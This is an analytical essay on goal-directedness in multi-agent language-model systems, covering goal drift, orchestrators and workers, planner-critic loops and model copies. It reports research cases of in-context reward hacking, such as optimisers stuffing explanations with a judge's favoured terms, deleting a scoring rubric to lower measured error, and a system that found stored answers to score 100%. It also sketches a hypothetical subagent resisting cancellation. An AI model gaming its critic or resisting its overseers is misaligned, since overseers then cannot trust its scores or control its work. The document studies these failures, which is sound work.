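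Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put a model in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the market was designed so that the two goals required different purchases. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to switch. The drift score measured how much less of its budget the model spent on stocks that suited its assigned goal than it did in a run without this pressure. For example, if the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2.

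When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other. A system prompt could therefore outweigh later messages if it explicitly excluded the alternative goal.

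The weights also played a part. While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train into these models. An email about how higher profits would help pension funds had more effect than a blunt demand. This was an informal observation. The models also drifted in both directions, so a trained preference for one of the two goals can't be the whole explanation.

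A harder version required the model to switch goals. The system prompt made low emissions the real goal but told the model to pursue profit until the fund had met a set target. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases after the switch showed no drift in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking. Its only drift was small and came from failing to sell old holdings. The other models also drifted more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

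There are two competing explanations of why a history causes drift. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, attribute it to dilution. As observations and error messages pile up, the original task becomes a smaller part of the context, and the system starts to satisfy local demands instead. One remedy they propose is to reinsert the task at intervals. Arike and colleagues had already tested something close to the dilution theory by replacing the profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. With one exception, drift fell well below its original level. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with a nonsense sentence, and drift grew as these replies accumulated.

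This suggests that models imitate the pattern of behaviour in their context. If so, repeating the goal may help less than removing the old behaviour from the context. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A repeated token is also a poor substitute for thousands of words of competing business news, so dilution may still matter in real work.

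Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, run the fund until it had drifted, and had each newer model take over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. A strong model in a scaffold could inherit drift in the same way whenever it continues from a cheaper model's transcript.

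Some models could identify the right goal but did not carry it out. After a long phase with a different goal, they put each new quarter's money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Unclear instructions were partly responsible, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the system prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. Recovery also depended on the task. Nearly all the models recovered from the same kind of inherited history when they had to order patients in a simulated emergency department, which is a simpler decision.

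Two of Menon and colleagues' experiments come close to a swap test. In one, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions but left the history in place. In the other, the system prompt required profit and was immediately followed by a user message asking for low emissions.

| Model | New system prompt against the run's history | System prompt against the user's message |
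|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | the new prompt prevailed | the system prompt prevailed in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without reasoning | the new prompt prevailed | the user's message usually prevailed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | the history prevailed | the user's message usually prevailed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | the new prompt usually prevailed | the system prompt did better than without reasoning |
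| Qwen3-235B | the history prevailed | the system prompt did better than in any other model outside the GPT family |

Which text determined the goal varied by model. Gemini followed the user's message, in Qwen the history could override a rewritten prompt, and the GPT-5 models followed the system prompt over both. Every model received the same conflicting texts except for the history, which each had produced itself, so which text a model followed depended largely on its weights. This is a problem for the plain-language view, because a reader who finds two goals in a scaffold's files can't tell which one the system will pursue without knowing how its model resolves such conflicts.

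The two experiments leave some doubt about why the models behaved as they did. In the first, emails and news kept pushing for profit after the prompt had changed, so the history was not the only influence in that direction. In the second, the user's message always favoured lower emissions, so a model with environmental goals would have behaved just like one that followed the latest instruction. Menon and colleagues also saw signs in some transcripts that the model had identified the scenario as a test. All of these models are now several releases old, and current ones may prioritise the texts differently, which is another reason to repeat the swap test after every change of model.

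### Goals that borrow their machinery

*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, treats the goal as primary and dependent on machinery that isn't part of it, rather than as a property of a system built to have one. The idea comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who divides things that reproduce into three kinds. The first kind, such as a bacterium, reproduces by its own means. The second, such as an animal, does too, but its cells can also reproduce. The third, such as a virus, has to use the reproductive machinery of a host cell, and Godfrey-Smith calls it a scaffolded reproducer.

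By analogy, the post defines a scaffolded agent as something that can achieve its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that is not its own. It contrasts this with an agent that has a "goal-shaped hole", which can pursue many different goals but needs someone to supply one. A line in a memory file resembles a scaffolded agent, while a language model in a scaffold resembles an agent with a goal-shaped hole. Suppose the bus system's notes contain the sentence "always recommend the option with the lowest purchase price". The sentence can do nothing alone, but once a planner reads it and copies it into the next set of notes, it can influence a series of reports. If the council later changes to a better model, the sentence may continue to influence reports through that more capable model.

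The post presents this as an experiment in borrowing a concept, and the concept is rather loose. The items on a shopping list also get bought only through someone else's abilities, and few people would call the list an agent. The post suggests "scaffolded optimizer" as a less committing term for something that reaches an outcome despite a certain range of obstacles. But if the shop has no milk, it is the shopper who tries another shop. The sentence in the bus system's notes depends on the planner in the same way, so it seems more accurate to call the sentence a goal and reserve "agent" for the sentence and planner together.

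The idea is still useful because it draws attention to goals that outlast the component that first wrote them. A search for the source of a bad recommendation should include old notes as well as the current prompt and model. Deleting a written goal from one file may not be enough if other instances have already copied it.

The opposite case is a system with many components but no stored goal. Imagine that the bus system's critic always asks for more evidence, while the control code removes the weakest paragraphs whenever a draft becomes too long to fit in the planner's context. The reports settle at about twelve pages. If someone adds six pages of appendices, the code trims later versions back to about that length, and if someone cuts the report to five pages, the critic asks for more evidence until it grows back. No prompt, plan or line of code mentions twelve pages. Later sections describe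 how more serious objectives can arise from such interactions.

Whether twelve pages counts as a goal depends on which account of agency one uses. The case for calling it one is weak by Dennett's test, since the length can already be predicted from the critic's habit and the trimming rule. It isn't a goal under List's conditions, because no state of the system represents that length as desirable.

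The swap test works on either account. A less demanding critic would shorten the reports and a larger context window would lengthen them, so the test would show that at least two components matter. But neither component specifies the length, and no file in the scaffold has a sentence stating it that someone could correct. It is also hard to rule out that the model's weights contain a preference for reports of a certain length, in a form that nobody can read. Running the same scaffold on several differently trained models would help to check this. If the reports always settled at about the same length, the critic's instructions and the trimming rule would be a more likely cause than the weights.

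## In an orchestrator-worker system, is the orchestrator the agent?

People most readily take the planner for the agent in the bus-report system because it reads the council's request and directs the searchers. If this view is right, anyone who wants to predict the system can study the planner and treat the other instances as its equipment. How well the view holds depends largely on what the workers decide for themselves.

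### One run, from request to answer

Anthropic's research system is a well-documented example. Suppose a user asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The orchestrator reads the request, judges how much work it needs and writes a plan. Under the rules in its prompt, a simple fact gets one worker with three to ten tool calls, a comparison gets two to four workers, and complex research gets more than ten workers. Anthropic added such rules because early versions sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question.

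The orchestrator then divides up the companies and writes a brief for each worker. Anthropic has found that a good brief contains an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Each worker searches, evaluates the results and searches again in its own context, then returns only condensed findings. The orchestrator waits for the workers to finish, so one slow search can hold up everything. In the meantime, it can't redirect a worker that has misunderstood its brief, and the workers can't consult one another.

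Once the orchestrator has merged enough findings, a separate instance matches the claims to their sources and adds citations before the user receives the result. Long outputs, such as code or data, can bypass the orchestrator. Anthropic recommends that workers save them to files and send the orchestrator only a reference, because information gets lost when one instance after another summarises it.

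The team answered the question about board members, while a single instance, searching slowly in sequence, did not. But a single instance uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single instance.

Anthropic's later advice is more sceptical of multi-agent designs. In its January 2026 guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, it warned that some teams spent months on elaborate designs and then got equivalent results by improving the prompt of a single instance (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*). It also estimated that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent (reported in Coleman, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*). In October 2026 Anthropic advised developers on when to merge workers back into the main loop, which can improve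 quality as well as cut cost. If one instance can do the workers' tasks and produce the same result, the division between orchestrator and workers was an engineering convenience, and it would be odd to think it separated one agent from another.

### The case for the orchestrator

One can argue that the orchestrator is the only agent, just as a biologist is the only agent when she uses a program, however sophisticated, to predict how a protein folds. Only the orchestrator has access to the request, the plan and the findings together, and it decides when the work is finished. A worker receives one part of the task and stops running once it has reported. If a developer moves the workers to another model, or replaces one with an ordinary database query, the orchestrator will still be trying to produce the same report.

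The orchestrator also influences the workers more than they influence it. A change to the orchestrator's prompt affects every brief it writes, and Anthropic found that even small changes could unpredictably alter the workers' behaviour.

Dennett's test gives the same answer in simple cases. Suppose the searcher assigned to winter range finds nothing. Someone who assumes that the planner wants a sound report will predict that it will issue a second brief with different instructions. Assuming that the searcher wants one too adds nothing to this prediction, since the searcher's run is over.

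### What the workers decide

The orchestrator sees the whole task but not most of the evidence. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the system consistently chose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, presumably without being asked to. An orchestrator that reads only summaries would have had trouble detecting this, because a summary of a poor source can look much like a summary of a good one. This preference, introduced during source selection, shaped the final answers until Anthropic largely solved the problem by adding advice on source quality to the prompts.

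Workers can also have information that the orchestrator needs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, describe a run in which one instance operated a phone app for a supervising instance. The app required usernames in a certain format. The phone instance didn't report this and the supervisor didn't request it, so the logins kept failing and eventually the task failed. Someone who knew the supervisor's goal could not have predicted this outcome without also knowing what the worker had left out.

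A worker may refuse its task. Suppose the planner asks a searcher for the home addresses of drivers who have complained about diesel fumes, and the searcher's model declines because of its privacy training. Refusal alone is weak evidence of agency, since a power saw with a safety switch also stops. A searcher that declined and then suggested an anonymous survey would be a better candidate for agency, because the simplest explanation of its behaviour would include both what it was trying to find out and what it was trying to avoid.

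A worker that gets around obstacles in its own search may well be an agent within its task. The orchestrator can still be an agent too, just as a firm can be an agent although its employees are. Which description is more useful depends on the outcome being predicted. The orchestrator's goal is the better guide to whether the bus report will cover winter range, but the workers are the better guide to whose figures it will use. The swap test can check this by changing the worker model. If the orchestrator's briefs stay the same but the report shifts towards the manufacturers' view, part of the system's goal lies in the workers.

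### Managed and unmanaged workers

Subagents range from *managed* to *unmanaged*. A managed subagent has a defined task and can't use certain options. Another agent sets these limits and can stop it, replace it or rewrite its instructions without its consent. An unmanaged subagent chooses freely among the means to its goal and resists interference. For example, if the council dropped its question about winter range halfway through a run, an unmanaged searcher might keep working on it and start new searches to stop the planner from cancelling its task.

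In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator closely manages workers at the start of a task, when it sets their limits, and at the end, when it decides what to do with their findings, but nothing manages them in between. The longer a worker runs before reporting, the less managed it is, even if its instructions stay the same. Anthropic expects to move to a design in which instances work concurrently and create new workers when needed, so a worker could also become a manager.

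Tighter management usually excludes some good options along with the bad ones. A searcher that may use only government websites will never quote a sales brochure, but it will also miss the drivers' union's survey of breakdowns. A developer can instead choose a model whose trained dispositions already favour honesty and cooperation, and trust it to work mostly on its own. Such a worker may do better work, but it is less like a tool, because the orchestrator's control now depends on the worker's own dispositions.

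### How much of a goal survives a brief

If briefs passed on the orchestrator's goals perfectly, workers' freedom would matter less, because they would use it to pursue those goals. The software company Cognition argued in 2025 that passing on goals this well is hard. According to LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, Cognition's argument is that dividing the work makes it harder to ensure that each worker has the context it needs.

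Cemri and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how such systems fail. Six experts read records of 150 runs and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. OpenAI's o1 model then applied these labels to 1,642 runs of seven systems. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

| Category | Failures, as a share of all those recorded |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | repeating steps 15.7%; not recognising that the task is complete 12.4%; disobeying the task's requirements 11.8%; losing earlier context 2.8%; disobeying an assigned role 1.5% |
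| Misalignment between instances (32.35%) | acting differently from the stated reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; assuming instead of asking 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another instance's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | incorrect checks 9.1%; missing or incomplete checks 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

The percentages for the three categories of failure add up to 100%, so they are shares of failures rather than of runs. An earlier version of the paper, based on just over 200 runs, gave 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cites those figures.

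Three of the 14 kinds of failure plainly concern what passes between instances: assuming instead of asking, ignoring input and withholding information. Together they make up less than a tenth of the failures. Adding disobeyed requirements and drift brings the total to about 29%, but a single instance can fail in those ways too. The brief therefore looks like one weak point among several. This estimate is rough because the labels describe symptoms rather than causes. Cemri and colleagues point out that when information is missing, one instance may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it from the context.

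Some requirements disappear even when the user states them. ChatDev imitates a software company, with instances cast as the CEO and other officers. When the researchers asked it for a word game that picked a new word each day without a fixed word bank, it still wrote a program with a fixed list. Its success rate on programming tasks rose by 15.6% after they added a final check of the product against the overall objective. This suggests the system had been losing part of the goal and that restating it at the end recovered some of it, although any additional check might have helped.

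The percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Most of the runs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o1 found only 77% of the failures that human experts had marked in a test set. The mix of failures also depends on the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines instances that keep their own private contexts, and it excludes repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations because they presuppose a shared process. These three failures account for about a fifth of Cemri and colleagues' total. The exclusion seems too broad, since a lone worker can also repeat steps. The same taxonomy adds "scope distortion" as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification, which fits the idea that a separate context makes it easier to misread a brief. A brief can omit ethical limits as well as practical ones, as a later section discusses.

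### Training only the orchestrator

Developers can settle part of the question by choosing which instances learn from the result. Moonshot AI did this with a model that starts its own workers. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The workers ran on fixed snapshots of a model from partway through training. The orchestrator's training treated their answers as observations of the environment, much like web search results.

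For a task x and a solution y, the reward was

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting workers, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. But an orchestrator could collect that reward by starting many workers without dividing the task sensibly, so the second term rewards it for subtasks that the workers complete. The last term scores the quality of the solution. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two terms, to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the quality of the solution.

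Moonshot also limited the number of *critical steps* in a run, which counts only the slowest worker at each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾)

S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i is the number that worker i takes. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three workers, which then take 8, 12 and 20 steps. The stage takes 21 critical steps. If the orchestrator instead divides the same work into parts of 13, 13 and 14 steps, the stage takes 15. Adding a worker with a trivial job doesn't reduce that number, so the limit encourages dividing the work evenly.

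This training supports the view that the orchestrator is the agent. Jørgensen and colleagues require an agent's policy to respond to changes in the other mechanisms. If Moonshot had used less reliable workers, the orchestrator would presumably have learned to brief them differently or check their answers more often, but the workers' weights would have stayed the same whatever the orchestrator did. Moonshot also replaced the workers, starting with small models to save computing power and later switching to larger ones.

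Frozen workers can still influence the outcome. They keep the dispositions from their earlier training, and only their task-relevant outputs return to the orchestrator. If they favour prominent sources and the final score doesn't penalise this, nothing in the orchestrator's training will correct it.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the team scored 78.4% and a single instance scored 60.6%. But a single instance that discarded its old context when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement may come from better use of context rather than from teamwork. On a test of broad searches, the team raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

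In its announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI claims that the system can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi is the only industrial system in its sample whose developers explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, but they didn't publish enough for others to reproduce the training.

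### One reward for every member

Moonshot decided against training all the members jointly on one shared reward, partly because the quality of the finished report doesn't show how well each worker did. Under joint training, the planner and every searcher would have received the report's score after each run, and training would have adjusted them all.

This problem grows with the size of the team. Suppose a report succeeds only if every searcher does, and that careful searchers succeed 90% of the time and careless ones 70%. If the only careless searcher in a team of three becomes careful, the report's chance of success rises from 57% to 73%. In a team of twenty, it rises only from 9.5% to 12.2%, a difference that would take many more runs to detect. Moonshot's other reason was instability. When all the members are learning at once, a habit that suits the others today may not suit them tomorrow.

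If joint training did work, it would weaken the case that the orchestrator is the only agent. A searcher would be rewarded when the report was good, whether or not it had followed its brief, so it might learn to ignore a bad brief. The planner might learn a shorthand that only the searchers trained with it understood. A new searcher of equal ability would then do worse than the one it replaced, so the workers would no longer be interchangeable, and an auditor might be unable to read the briefs.

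The whole group would then be a more plausible single agent, since training would have adapted every member to the same result. But a shared reward doesn't guarantee that they act as a single agent. The planner and the searchers might settle on a clumsy format for their findings and keep it because neither side could gain by switching alone, whereas a single agent choosing for both would switch them together.

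### A director with no model in it

In some systems, no model directs the work. Bernstein, a system that coordinates coding instances, uses ordinary Python code to choose the next task, assign it and decide whether to retry it. Its design record, *ADR-006* (2026), allows a model to break a goal into tasks beforehand and to review work afterwards, but both are optional. A user can write the plan in a file instead of having a model produce it.

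The developers had seen the alternative fail in a programming competition, where a model instance managed a team of 12. It regularly stopped handing out tasks, which left the workers idle, and better prompts didn't solve the problem. A scheduler written in code always makes the same decision for the same queue and workers, so programmers can reproduce a mistake and fix it. It also uses no tokens on coordination, but it can't recognise an ambiguous task or a mistaken plan. The record contains no measurements and reflects one project's experience.

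Suppose a councillor writes a plan for the bus report with three searches and a draft, and Bernstein runs it. The scheduler tracks which tasks are finished but has no information about buses, and each searcher has only its own task. If the winter-range database is offline, the scheduler will follow its retry rules and then stop, as anyone who had read the code would expect. The councillor understood the goal but takes no part in the run. The system therefore has no orchestrator that could be the agent, because no component both directs the work and understands what it is for.

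The system as a whole may still be an agent, because Bernstein also lets workers add tasks to the queue. The winter-range searcher could add a request for a neighbouring town's breakdown records. The scheduler would pass this to another worker, which might add another task. The system would then work around the missing database much as a good planner would, although the scheduler had not detected the problem. To predict such a run, one would have to read the tasks that the workers add, because the scheduler's code shows only the order in which tasks will run.

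## What does a planner-critic loop pursue?

No single instance directs a planner-critic loop either. The planner writes each draft and the critic decides whether to accept it, so the pair may pursue something that neither pursues alone. An older machine-learning design divides the labour in a similar way, and it is simple enough that one can prove what its two parts together maximise.

### The actor-critic puzzle

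An actor-critic system is a reinforcement-learning program in which an actor chooses an action and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, analyses a version with a single decision. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's prediction for the chosen action A, so the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², where R is the reward received. This utility depends only on the prediction's accuracy, so the critic does as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

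The planner and critic together seem to maximise reward, although neither does so alone. This matters for safety because researchers use causal diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of this system, with only the critic as an agent, implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although in practice it steers both. Kenton and colleagues offered a coarser diagram, with one agent whose utility is the reward, as another accurate description, but did not prove that it was accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 17, using the same matching of detailed and simple models that they apply to voters.

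Suppose that an action leads to either a good state or a bad one, and that the expected reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad one. Action 0 reaches the good state with probability 0.3, and action 1 with probability 0.8. An accurate critic predicts:

Q(0) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Q(1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The actor therefore takes action 1. A single agent that maximised reward, with no critic, would compare the same two sums and make the same choice. The proof is this comparison with letters in place of numbers. If r₀ and r₁ are the expected rewards in the bad and good states, and s₀ and s₁ are the chances that actions 0 and 1 reach the good state, both models choose action 1 exactly when

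s₀r₁ + (1 − s₀)r₀ ≤ s₁r₁ + (1 − s₁)r₀

The two models therefore agree under any change to the state or the reward. If action 1's chance of reaching the good state falls to 0.1, its true value becomes 0.27.

| | Q(0) | Q(1) | Action taken | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 |
| After it, with an accurate critic | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.41 |
| After it, with a stale critic | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.27 |

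With a stale critic, the actor's own utility is still 0.76, and only the reward has fallen. Proposition 17 doesn't cover this case, because its mapping translates changes to the action, the state and the reward but not changes to the critic.

The proof also assumes that the critic is accurate about both actions. W requires less, because it depends only on the prediction for the action taken. If the critic learns that action 1 is now worth 0.27 but wrongly puts action 0 at 0.2, the actor will never try action 0. The critic's predictions will still be right on average, but the pair will lose 0.14 of reward each time. Actor-critic systems usually reduce this risk by sometimes trying unpromising actions.

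### From prediction to approval

The theorem does not itself cover language models, so applying it to them is an inference. A planner that revises until the critic approves resembles the actor, but in many scaffolds the critic resembles the stale critic. It compares the draft with its instructions, and nothing that happens after delivery changes how it judges. If the council buys buses that fail in January, the critic will still approve the next report with the same flaw. Where approval and quality diverge, treating approval as the loop's goal best predicts what it will do.

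In each round, the critic's call receives the draft, the criteria and perhaps some earlier drafts, and returns comments and often a score. The planner's next call receives the draft and those comments. Because the weights are fixed, any improvement has to come through this text.

Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used one model to write an answer, comment on it and revise it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts its gain at about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, after two to four rounds. In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues also introduced in 2023, the model attempts a whole task, gets feedback on the result, writes a note about what went wrong, and receives that note as input on its next attempt. In Self-Refine, by contrast, the model may have only the draft to base its comments on.

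The criticism does seem to contribute something. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) compared the same model's revisions with and without critiques from a 0.6-billion-parameter critic. The critique helped, so the extra call alone can't explain the gain. A 32-billion-parameter critic often gave more complete comments but improved the final answers only modestly.

Revision is less dependable when an answer isn't simply right or wrong. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), revision consistently improved results on a mathematics competition. On open-ended questions that a model graded, repeated revision raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 66.64 to 68.40 but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 51.72 to 48.20.

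### When the score rises and the work doesn't

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether a critic's scores remain reliable over several rounds. They had a model revise 23 college application essays five times each. A second instance of the same model scored every version on a ten-point scale, using a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style, and passed its scores and comments to the first instance. Human raters later applied the same rubric, with three reading each essay and none seeing more than one version from the same run.

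With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which stalled and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Researchers call this divergence *in-context reward hacking*, meaning that a system raises a measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, through the text in its context rather than through training. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

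Pan and colleagues distinguish the essay experiment from another 2024 experiment, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. Toxicity was outside that loop's stated criterion, whereas in the essay experiment the judge and the humans disagreed about the criterion itself.

The same thing can happen when a loop revises instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that rewrote the prompts of contract-review systems. One judge compared each system's explanations with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain key terms. The optimiser, an instance that proposed new prompts, told the system to begin every explanation with a passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified faulty clauses no more precisely than before. This is one engineer's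 account of single runs on small test sets, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The cause is clear enough, since changing the wording was easier than improving the analysis.

In another of Wahi's loops, an optimiser meant to improve a judge of code quality replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the control code filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because the human scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the code selected the prompt with no rubric. No prompt contained an instruction to do this, but the loop was pursuing whatever lowered the average error that the code compared.

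Newer models differ in how far they can inflate a score. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), models rewrote the rhetoric of scientific papers and AI reviewers scored the results. Claude Opus 4.8's rewrites raised the average score by 0.289 points under the standard instructions and 0.463 under strict ones, compared with 0.021 and 0.045 for GPT-5.5's. Over repeated rounds of rewriting, most of the gain came by the second round.

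A rising score can also reflect real improvement. The system in *AppliedScientist* (2026) can run experiments as well as edit text. It revised 30 papers in response to an AI reviewer, whose average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53. A second AI reviewer's scores also rose, which the researchers took as a sign of real gains. This is some evidence, but the two AI reviewers may share biases. The 6.53 is also an average of each paper's highest-scoring revision, and picking the highest of several scores raises the average even if the scores vary only by chance.

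*Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation* (2025), which checked its scoring method with 16 experts, found that models rarely improved a scientific paper's related work section when given explicit feedback on it. They lost track of comments when there were several, made edits that worsened the draft, and sometimes failed even to adjust its length.

### One model in both roles

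When the planner and the critic run on the same model, the critic may be convinced by the same mistakes. Suppose the planner makes a serious error in 20% of its drafts. If the critic misses 10% of these errors, 2% of all drafts will pass the first reading with a serious error. If the critic shares the planner's blind spots and misses 60%, that figure rises to 12%.

There is some evidence of such blind spots. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), models looked for mistakes in written reasoning about audio recordings. Only two did better on their own reasoning than on other models', and some of the strongest critics did clearly worse on their own. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI rewrites of 60 papers raised AI reviewers' scores, and that GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. The researchers connect this with models' known preference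 for their own writing, although GPT reviewers might just reward polished prose more.

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) found the opposite in a recent model. GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and also judged whether each of its actions had succeeded. It wrongly passed only 19 of the 264 actions that people had marked as failures (about 7%), fewer than any other critic in the comparison. So a capable model doesn't always judge its own actions leniently. But GPT-6 Astra was judging finished actions. In a revision loop, the planner responds to the critic's comments, and an initially strict critic may become more lenient over successive rounds.

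The essay experiment suggests that shared history is one reason. Pan and colleagues had each version scored by a fresh instance of the judge, with the same model and rubric but no record of the earlier rounds. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so sharing a model can't by itself explain the inflation. When the writer and the judge had both seen the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one had seen more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues never paired two different models, so it is unclear whether a judge running on a different model, but with the same history, would also have inflated its scores.

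An easy precaution is to give the critic a fresh context in every round, so that the earlier conversation can't influence it. But a planner that remembers past rejections can still learn what the critic will accept. Wahi uses a fresh critic, but his optimiser remembers the objections to its recent drafts while it retries, and he acknowledges that this can lead it to satisfy the grader rather than do the task.

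### Critics that can run tests

In 2026 Anthropic described a software-building scaffold made up of a planner, a generator and an evaluator. According to OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, a summary posted on a forum, instances that judged their own work consistently overrated mediocre results. Anthropic therefore used a separate evaluator as the critic, tuned it to be sceptical, and had it operate the finished application through a browser. It can detect a button that has stopped working even when the code looks fine, so its verdict can change with the outcome, as the accurate critic's predictions do in the actor-critic example.

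Tests of this kind can keep revision useful for a long time. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four models spent four hours improving programs for difficult optimisation problems, while a scorer ran each attempt and returned the result. Their average performance rose by more than 400 points. On one problem the researchers followed closely, OpenAI's o4-mini-high was still improving significantly well into the run.

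A developer can also train the critic so that its comments lead to better revisions. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trained the generator and critic together in a system that builds web pages, then paired generators and critics from earlier and later in training. Every version of the generator made better revisions with later critics, and the score rose from 38.4 for an early pair to 41.5 for the latest.

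Supplying a critic with even a few correct answers can keep its verdicts accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from an evaluator's verdicts and at first became more accurate. Later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get the evaluator to accept wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. This experiment changed the model's weights, so the same remedy may not work as well in a loop that only revises text.

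Tests can mislead a loop as well. *COBALT* (2026) examines what models do when some test cases are wrong. The model can't change the tests, so it must choose between keeping a correct program that fails and making it incorrect so that it passes. A system may also pass tests without solving the problems. In some of Wahi's early runs, a system with file access found stored answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without that access, the same system scored 68.1%.

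The bus report would allow only some of these checks. A critic with tools could recalculate the running costs and open every source, but it couldn't check whether the buses will break down in winter. The loop would be under pressure to get the costs right, but its forecast of winter reliability would only have to convince the critic. To find out what the critic tracks, a tester could double the electricity price in a copy of the database after the searchers have reported. If the critic checks the figures, it will send the draft back. If it only reads the draft, it will approve a report whose figures are now wrong, just as the stale critic went on recommending action 1.

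## Do many copies of one model form one agent?

Whether many copies of one model form one agent depends on what they share besides their weights. A planner and a critic have different jobs even when they run on the same model. In a swarm, a hundred instances may share both the model and the instructions, so they could be seen as one agent working in a hundred places.

### What copies share

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same trained dispositions. Given the same text, they tend to give similar answers and are likely to make the same mistakes, which weakens voting among them (discussed in a later section). But each copy has its own context, and copies may also have different stored notes and tasks.

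Copies of one model may also differ in the reward they are trained on. The essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes two copies that solve different parts of a maths problem and are rewarded only if together they solve the whole problem. They have separate contexts but share a reward. It also describes Claude and GPT taking turns to write one text while being trained as a single player, so that they share a context and a reward but have different weights. In both cases training favours habits that help the partner. It does not favour such habits in copies that are rewarded separately, however similar they are.

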